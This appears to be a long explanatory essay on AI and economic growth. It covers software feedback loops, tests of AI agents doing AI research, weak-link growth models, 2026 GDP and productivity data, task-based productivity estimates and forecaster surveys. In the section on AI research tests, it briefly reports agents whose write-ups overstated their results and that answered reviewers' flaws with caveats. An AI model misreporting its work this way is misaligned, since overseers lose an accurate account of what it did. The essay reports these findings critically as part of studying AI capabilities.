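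Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure.

This makes a software loop more plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop could run on a fixed number of chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and co-authors cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments and other training. Researchers found the recent algorithms while the stock of chips was more than tripling every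 year, and they might have found far fewer without that growth.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The models described so far also assume that a company can use any number of AI researchers at the same time. Doubling them may less than double the speed of progress, but adding more always helps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

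AI research also has steps that can't be done in parallel. Training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let researchers train more models at once but don't shorten the chain. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, which is hard if they are copies of one model and tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

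The outcome depends on how fast technology for working in parallel improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the earlier conditions still apply. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only as fast as technology in general, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

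Hardly anyone has studied which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with all the information the others have. Automation could therefore bring a large one-off jump in research speed before these limits matter much. AI could also get around the limits by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer rounds of them.

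### Tests of AI doing AI research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. They wrote eight problems similar to those AI companies work on, such as selecting training data, and kept them secret so no model could have seen the answers. In each run, one AI described experiments in words and interpreted the results. Another AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

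The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

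The final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023 with no clear acceleration. So the recent models mostly reach a good result sooner, which saves computing time but is less impressive than reaching results that nobody else could.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the published literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. The problems may not have required invention, or 40 hours on one chip may have been too little for it.

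A more worrying result for automated research came from hiding the scoring rules. On four of the problems, two models received a vaguer description of the goal and no way to check their score, and their efficiency fell by about half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, but most real research has no scoring rule to consult.

AI did much worse when the question was completely open. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for chips. The human researchers then graded the results, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

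The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had selected by hand or made up, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the research. They stopped after spending less than half of the $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

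This is a sample of two, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. But biased grading doesn't easily explain why the AI stopped early with most of the money unspent.

Epoch AI tested something in between, an open search with a measurable result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' reports overstated the results. The test covered only one invention, and the agents might do better at matching another.

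Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

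The AI companies report more progress than these tests suggest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research. The company may be right, since it can see work that outsiders can't. But choosing a learning rate and choosing a new type of model each count as one decision, so people may still be making the few that matter most.

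These remaining human decisions could strongly affect the feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to Cunningham and co-authors' model and found that AI progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions. Even then, it would fail once experiments took up more than about 30 percent of spending. AI companies probably already exceed that level, given how much of their research compute goes to experiments.

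### From better AI to a larger economy

Fast progress in AI research would not necessarily make AI much better at other work. Cunningham and co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. A computer can check within minutes whether a new algorithm is faster, so AI gets plenty of practice at finding faster ones. It gets much less feedback on whether it handled a difficult negotiation well. Narrow capabilities could therefore start improving faster while broad ones keep improving at their usual pace.

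Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that even AI that is good at all kinds of research might contribute less to growth than AI that does ordinary jobs. Research is a small part of the economy, and much of past growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. They also expect that an AI able to do every part of a researcher's job would already be able to do many other jobs.

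The condition for explosive growth partly supports them. Fully automating research outside software and chips would add only 0.54 to the sum, while fully automating production would add 1. Chip research has a much larger weight, but its output is more AI labour, which benefits the economy only to the extent that there is work for it to do.

In the same model, if AI does 5 percent of production and 5 percent of research outside computing, doubling AI labour raises output by only about 5 percent. For the economy to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, AI labour would have to double roughly two to three and a half times a year. If AI did 30 percent of each, one doubling would raise output by 38 percent, and a doubling every two to three years would be enough for the same growth.

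## What could hold growth back?

Amodei himself expects the "country of geniuses" to run short of things other than intelligence. Just as economists ask what one more worker would add to output, Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal return to intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five reasons why the answer may be "not much":

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
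- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- People have laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physics sets limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit of information.

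He expects these limits to slow AI down a lot at first and less later, because AI can look for ways around all of them except the laws of physics. It might replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells, build a bigger particle accelerator or help improve the system of clinical trials.

Amodei's main example is biology. He roughly estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on talent. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. At ten times the usual rate, biology would make 50 to 100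 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Slow clinical trials could hold growth back, but Amodei attributes much of their slowness to the drugs being tested. A cancer drug that adds only a few months of life needs a huge study to show that it works. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks his forecast could still come true with delays of about a year per drug.

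If technology advanced ten times as fast in every industry, growth of 2 percent a year would become about 22 percent. But biology is a favourable case because, as Amodei points out, medicines usually get used once they exist, unlike many other inventions. A better design for an apartment block still needs a site, a permit and a building crew. Health could also improve enormously without much effect on GDP. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that such gains could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

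In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader objected that they doubted anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argued instead that human imperfections and legal constraints will slow progress more than Amodei thinks, but neither source quantified the limits.

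### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold, even though the rest of the shuttle worked. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, in which one failure can ruin the whole product. Economists now call a task a "weak link" if production cannot do without it, so a shortage of it limits total output however abundant everything else is.

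Charles Jones applies the idea to computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). (He is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter. Divide all work into the tasks that AI will automate, with a combined output of M, and the remaining tasks, with a combined output of R. Total output is then

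Y^ρ = aR^ρ + bM^ρ

Here a and b are fixed weights, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ, as before. If tasks are complements, σ is below 1, so ρ is negative. If AI then became infinitely productive at its tasks, M would be infinite and M^ρ would be zero, so the last term would disappear, leaving only aR^ρ.

Incomes show how large that remaining term is. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks earns a share of income equal to its term's share of the right-hand side. If the automated tasks used to earn a share s, then aR^ρ made up 1 − s of the total, so

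(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

So the gain is finite even if AI is infinitely good at part of the work. The next table shows how much GDP would rise.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work, if a third of GDP | Cognitive work, if half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

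Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. They count cognitive work as a third of GDP because workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that is pay for cognitive work. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay also gives 19 percent, but for cognitive work worth half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2, a more pessimistic value.

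If the economy took ten years to realise these gains, a rise of 19 percent would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth. A rise of 50 percent would add about 4 points, and a rise of 238 percent would add about 13. So with cognitive work at a third of GDP, growth in Amodei's range requires a σ from near the bottom of the table.

However, the formula leaves out people's ability to change jobs, which matters a lot in GATE. Suppose everyone whose cognitive work AI has taken over moves to physical work, doubling the labour there. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 48 percent instead of 19, and by 138 percent once the capital used in the remaining tasks has doubled too. This is the best case, because it assumes that an accountant can become as good an electrician as those already in the trade. But even if only some people moved, output would rise by more than 19 percent.

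Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Like Epoch AI, Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of capital and labour, with estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also reflect firms automating whole tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share rose. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI, which may take over tasks that those computers couldn't do.

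### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing on the day it happens. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital share × (how much faster machines improve than people)

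For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Almost all of that growth came from machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of it would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at a fixed list of tasks, but the rest of the economy would have limited the gains.

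The weak point is the list of tasks. There are no official statistics on what fraction of work machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

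Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". Their own check found that if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and automation might explain almost none of the growth. A language model could easily be wrong by a factor of two about how American firms worked in 1957. The estimates have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that machines improved 5 percent a year faster than people, but six weeks later the figure was 3.6.

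### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They then run the model in two ways.

If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth would rise from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be just 13 percent higher than without any acceleration. Growth would follow nearly the same path for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people. In an intermediate version, where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, close to the top of Amodei's range, but not until long after 2100.

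In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a later run, from slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth is 13 percent in 2040.

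So a model with many weak links can produce growth in Amodei's range, but later than he seems to expect. But the fast simulation is more a thought experiment than a forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the long-run American rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, because the benefits depend on every link holding, while an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

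### How fast would automation have to be?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that the model has little to do with AI in particular, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas make machines better at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because that would be more profitable. AI could also make research more productive, or act as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment.

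The point about bottlenecks seems the most important of these. If human work becomes the scarce input, whoever automates more of it stands to earn a fortune. But that doesn't guarantee anyone will succeed, and the tasks people still do are often the ones machines are worst at. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't offer one.

The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI, and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

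This fits the result of Davidson and his co-authors that fast enough automation can outrun bottlenecks. How fast is enough for growth in Amodei's range? Jones and Tonetti's equations give an approximate answer. If people themselves hardly improve and capital's share of income stays about the same, then

growth of output per person = x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Output rises because people move into the tasks that are left. With the historical x of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to what happened.

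The next table turns the formula around and shows the x that growth of 10 or 20 percent would require.

| σ | Human tasks automated per year, for 10% growth | Human tasks automated per year, for 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 5% |

With σ at 0.3, growth of 10 to 20 percent a year would require automation to be about four to eight times as fast as it has been since 1950. At the historical pace, the amount of work that only people can do halves about every 40 years. It would have to halve about every ten years for 10 percent growth, and about every five for 20 percent. Even the computer industry automated at only 4.2 percent a year.

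Automation this fast would be hard to achieve, but it is not absurd. If half of human work is cognitive and AI takes over all of it within a decade, the economy grows by about 10 percent a year. To sustain that growth over the following decade, machines would have to take over half of the physical work as well. Growth explodes if the rate of automation keeps rising, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation.

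### Work that needs hands, or a human

Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Our balance, hands and eyesight improved over millions of years of evolution, but we did not evolve to do algebra. Jones and Tonetti think people will do some work for at least several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

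Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, robot software can now learn roughly as people do and mostly needs more data and computing power, while the hardware needs fairly ordinary engineering. The argument relies on a well-known graph by the research organisation METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks, and on the claim that the trend will extend to physical work. There are also some demonstrations of robots with skilful hands. But Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect success at cognitive tasks, so that success isn't much evidence about physical work such as plumbing.

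Self-driving cars are a better precedent for physical work, and Jones uses them as an example of delay. Cars without drivers now carry passengers in San Francisco, more than 20 years after the 2005 robot car race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Other robots may develop faster because many of their mistakes, such as dropping a box in a warehouse, are easily fixed, while a single serious mistake by a car in a million miles can kill someone.

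Some jobs may stay human because customers want them to. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but people with money to spare pay other people to do it. The essay also argues, much as Benjamin Jones does, that more of the same product is eventually worth little, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive.

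How much this matters depends on what is growing. Mines, factories and power plants don't depend on services like a barista's, so they could expand quickly while cafés stayed much the same. Slow growth in these services would still limit how much better off households feel, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of an economy where capital grows much faster than consumption. According to the essay on baristas, growth could accelerate dramatically, but probably only temporarily, and sustained growth of 30 percent a year is hard to imagine.

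### Rules and slow adoption

New technology also takes time to spread after it works. Jones (2025) explained in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, that electricity and computers took decades to raise GDP because firms first had to redesign their factories and reorganise their work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* likewise reports that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data years or decades after the inventions.

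Delay can push growth below Amodei's range even if the eventual gain is as large as he hopes. In the best case for automating cognitive work, output rises by 138 percent. That rise would add about 9 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, but only about 3 if it took thirty.

AI may well spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner who bought an electric motor had to rearrange the machines to get the full benefit, whereas an AI that can do everything a remote employee does can start with the company's existing email and software. This already seems to be happening to some extent in programming, where Coey describes AI as close to a digital worker. But expanding physical work is harder than replacing a remote employee. A drug company with ten times as many promising molecules needs more laboratories and more patients for its trials.

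Regulation becomes a bigger constraint as everything else speeds up. Suppose a new drug needs nine years of research and three years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from twelve years to just under four. Making the research infinitely fast would save less than another year, so most of any further reduction would have to come from faster trials and approval.

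Rules, unlike the speed at which cells grow, can change overnight if a government wants them to. Amodei suggests that AI could help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around clinical trials, or improve the science so that fewer human trials are necessary. But many rules exist because someone benefits from them, and those people can resist change however good the argument for it is. Better AI would help more with designing a faster approval process than with getting a legislature to adopt it.

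### Where the disagreement lies

Jones and Bayesian Investor disagree mostly about dates. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's model would produce roughly the same very fast growth as the blog predicts if robots could do general work around 2030 instead of in the 2040s or later. The value of σ matters most while the economy is only partly automated. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the pace of automation needed for 10 percent growth from 7 to 5 percent a year, which is still about three times the historical rate.

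The tasks that resist automation matter more over time. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, infinitely productive machines in the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3 and an equal initial share of income for each task. At 10 percent annual growth, output would rise that much in about 13 years. Growth could continue while people moved into the remaining jobs, but it would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

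Progress in AI alone is unlikely to settle the argument. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how soon it will arrive matters much less. If an AI proved a famous theorem, experts would learn little about σ or about how long it takes to rewire a house.

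## What do the data, forecasts and markets show so far?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a full year at the same pace, so growth in those three months was about 1.1 percent.

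A single quarter of GDP growth is weak evidence of a trend. U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 percent. In *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, Chinn (2026) cites an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter of 2026.

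Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator of AI's effects than GDP, which also rises when people work more. The next table shows productivity growth in American business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
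| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but the bureau first estimated only 3.6 percent for that quarter. Over longer periods, productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to roughly its long-run average. If hours worked stayed the same, 10 percent GDP growth would require 10 percent productivity growth, about four times the past year's rate.

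AI can't explain all of the recovery, since the current period starts three years before ChatGPT came out. Its effect could also be larger than the recovery suggests. Jones raises the possibility that each great invention since electricity only kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the latest of them. In that case, growth would stay near 2 percent even though AI mattered a great deal.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports one figure that looks more like an acceleration, a 5.0 percent rise in productivity at nonfinancial corporations over the year. But these companies produce more than half of nonfarm business output, and productivity across all nonfarm business rose by only 2.4 percent. Both figures can be right only if productivity fell in the rest of the sector, which includes banks and partnerships. Measurement error seems at least as likely, and the corporate figure is still preliminary.

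### Building datacentres and using them

A datacentre can add to GDP in two ways. While companies are building it, their spending counts as investment. Once it is running, it adds to GDP if the AI produces something people pay for or helps workers produce more. Construction spending adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend $100 billion more on datacentres this year than last year, the increase adds to growth, but if next year's total is the same as this year's, it adds nothing to next year's growth. Amodei's forecast is about the growth that comes from using the AI.

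Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6 percent. However, the United States imports many of its chips, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so a $100 million datacentre with $60 million of imported equipment adds $40 million to GDP.

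The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The equipment's direct contribution was therefore close to zero, although the calculation leaves out the construction of datacentres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

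The AI boom also affects the rest of the economy. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the rise in share prices has encouraged people to spend more, and that AI companies are taking workers and chips away from other investment. Investment in buildings other than datacentres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. The extra consumer spending adds to growth, while the loss of other investment reduces it. Both effects would weaken if the boom ended, whether or not anyone had found a good use for AI.

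No official statistic measures how much growth comes from using AI. Labour productivity can't isolate it, because it also rises when workers get more equipment. With the production function from the first section, 3 percent more capital per hour of work raises labour productivity by 1.2 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes this effect, so most estimates of the gains from using AI are estimates of TFP gains, which economists build up from individual tasks. TFP grew by only about 1 percent a year in the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues.

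### Estimates built from tasks

The method multiplies three numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving

Researchers usually call a task exposed if a language model, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes. They weight each task by its value, so the first number is a share of the economy. The second number is below 100 percent because AI is too expensive to set up for some tasks it could do. The third number is the saving as a share of the task's whole cost, including equipment.

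The best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity is from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu assumed that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23 percent of those will be worth automating within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving of 27 percent on labour. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost, so the total saving is about 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

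Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same method with more generous inputs. Their middle estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times the earlier estimate. Karger and colleagues report Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating.

Moderate changes to three numbers are enough to produce a tenfold difference, so a gap that large need not reflect a deep disagreement. In the next table, the first row is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other two use made-up inputs to show how the multiplication works.

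| | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Moderate inputs | 60% | 50% | 23% | 6.9% | 0.7 points |
| High inputs | 60% | 80% | 30% | 14.4% | 1.4 points |

Both published estimates rely on evidence from before 2025, and some of their inputs are now out of date. The 27 percent saving came from people working with a chat assistant, whereas today's agents can finish many tasks alone. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, not language models. AI has since become much cheaper for the same quality of work. Exposure has probably risen too, since the ratings were based on what GPT-4 could do.

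Acemoglu also argued that the experiments covered easy tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises the reasoning that AI will be harder to use for complex tasks that depend on context, so savings there should be smaller. This argument has weakened as models have improved at long and complicated work, but it still applies to tasks that depend on knowing a particular company and its customers.

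Even in the last row of the table, AI adds only 1.4 points a year to growth. The task-based method is an approximation for small changes, and it covers only savings on existing work. It leaves out new products, faster research and machines that build more machines, which produce most of the growth in models of very fast growth. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel themselves expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. A low task-based estimate therefore can't refute Amodei's forecast, but it does show that using AI to do existing office work more cheaply would not be enough to make the forecast come true.

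### Why the gains may arrive late

Measured productivity can stagnate or fall when a useful technology first arrives. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm of 100 workers produces $10 million a year. It takes five workers off their usual jobs and has them reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The five workers have produced a better way of running the firm, but statisticians don't count most such work as output. Two years later everyone is back at their usual jobs and the firm produces $11 million. Measured productivity has risen by 16 percent from its low point, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than when it started.

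Karger and colleagues report that some economists who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey made a similar argument. These economists expect companies to shift spending from workers to computing and datacentres first, with little effect on GDP until productivity improves.

The J-curve is plausible, but it makes the current figures harder to interpret. A firm that wastes five workers' time on useless software has the same 5 percent drop as one preparing for a large gain. Weak productivity today is therefore consistent with either success or failure, and only later data can show which. A sudden rise would also be hard to interpret, since part of it may be the return on work that firms did years earlier.

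### Better AI with little effect on GDP

AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than productivity. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. On average, the projects took human professionals about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

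The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This progress wouldn't necessarily show up in GDP yet. The simplest reason is that the latest GDP figures only go up to September, and Fable 5.2 came out in November.

A score of 41 percent also saves less money than it seems to. Imagine that a client tries AI first, pays $150 to run it and check the work, and hires a professional for $630 if the work isn't good enough. The expected cost is

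$150 + share of failures × $630

| Score | Expected cost per project | Compared with a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $764 | 21% more |
| 21% | $648 | 3% more |
| 41.3% | $520 | 17% less |
| 80% | $276 | 56% less |

With these costs, AI isn't worth trying until it succeeds on about 24 percent of projects. A rise from 2.5 to 21 percent therefore saves the client nothing, even though it is a huge improvement in AI. Above the threshold, savings grow quickly, so further improvements could suddenly start to raise output more. The threshold depends on the cost of checking the work, which is high for a building design and low for a short animation.

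The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs because each has a written brief, ends with a set of files, and does not require the AI to deal with clients or colleagues for months. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is a mistake to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. A new employee learns during the first months what the boss cares about and which figures are unreliable, but someone has to explain this to an AI agent repeatedly.

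Finally, cheaper work does not automatically raise output. If a company gets a $630 design for $150, real GDP rises only if the designer finds other useful work or clients order more designs. The GDP figure also depends on whether statisticians record a fall in the price of design or in the amount produced.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 forecasters with excellent track records (superforecasters) and 401 members of the public to forecast US growth. Respondents gave one forecast based on what they expected to happen and another that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This goes further than Amodei's "country of geniuses" because it includes capable robots.

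| Median forecast of growth per year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

No median forecast comes near growth of 10 percent a year, even 20 years after the arrival of AI that can do almost everything. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. The AI experts were less sure of the upper limit. Their combined forecasts for this scenario gave at least a 10 percent chance of growth of 10 percent a year or more.

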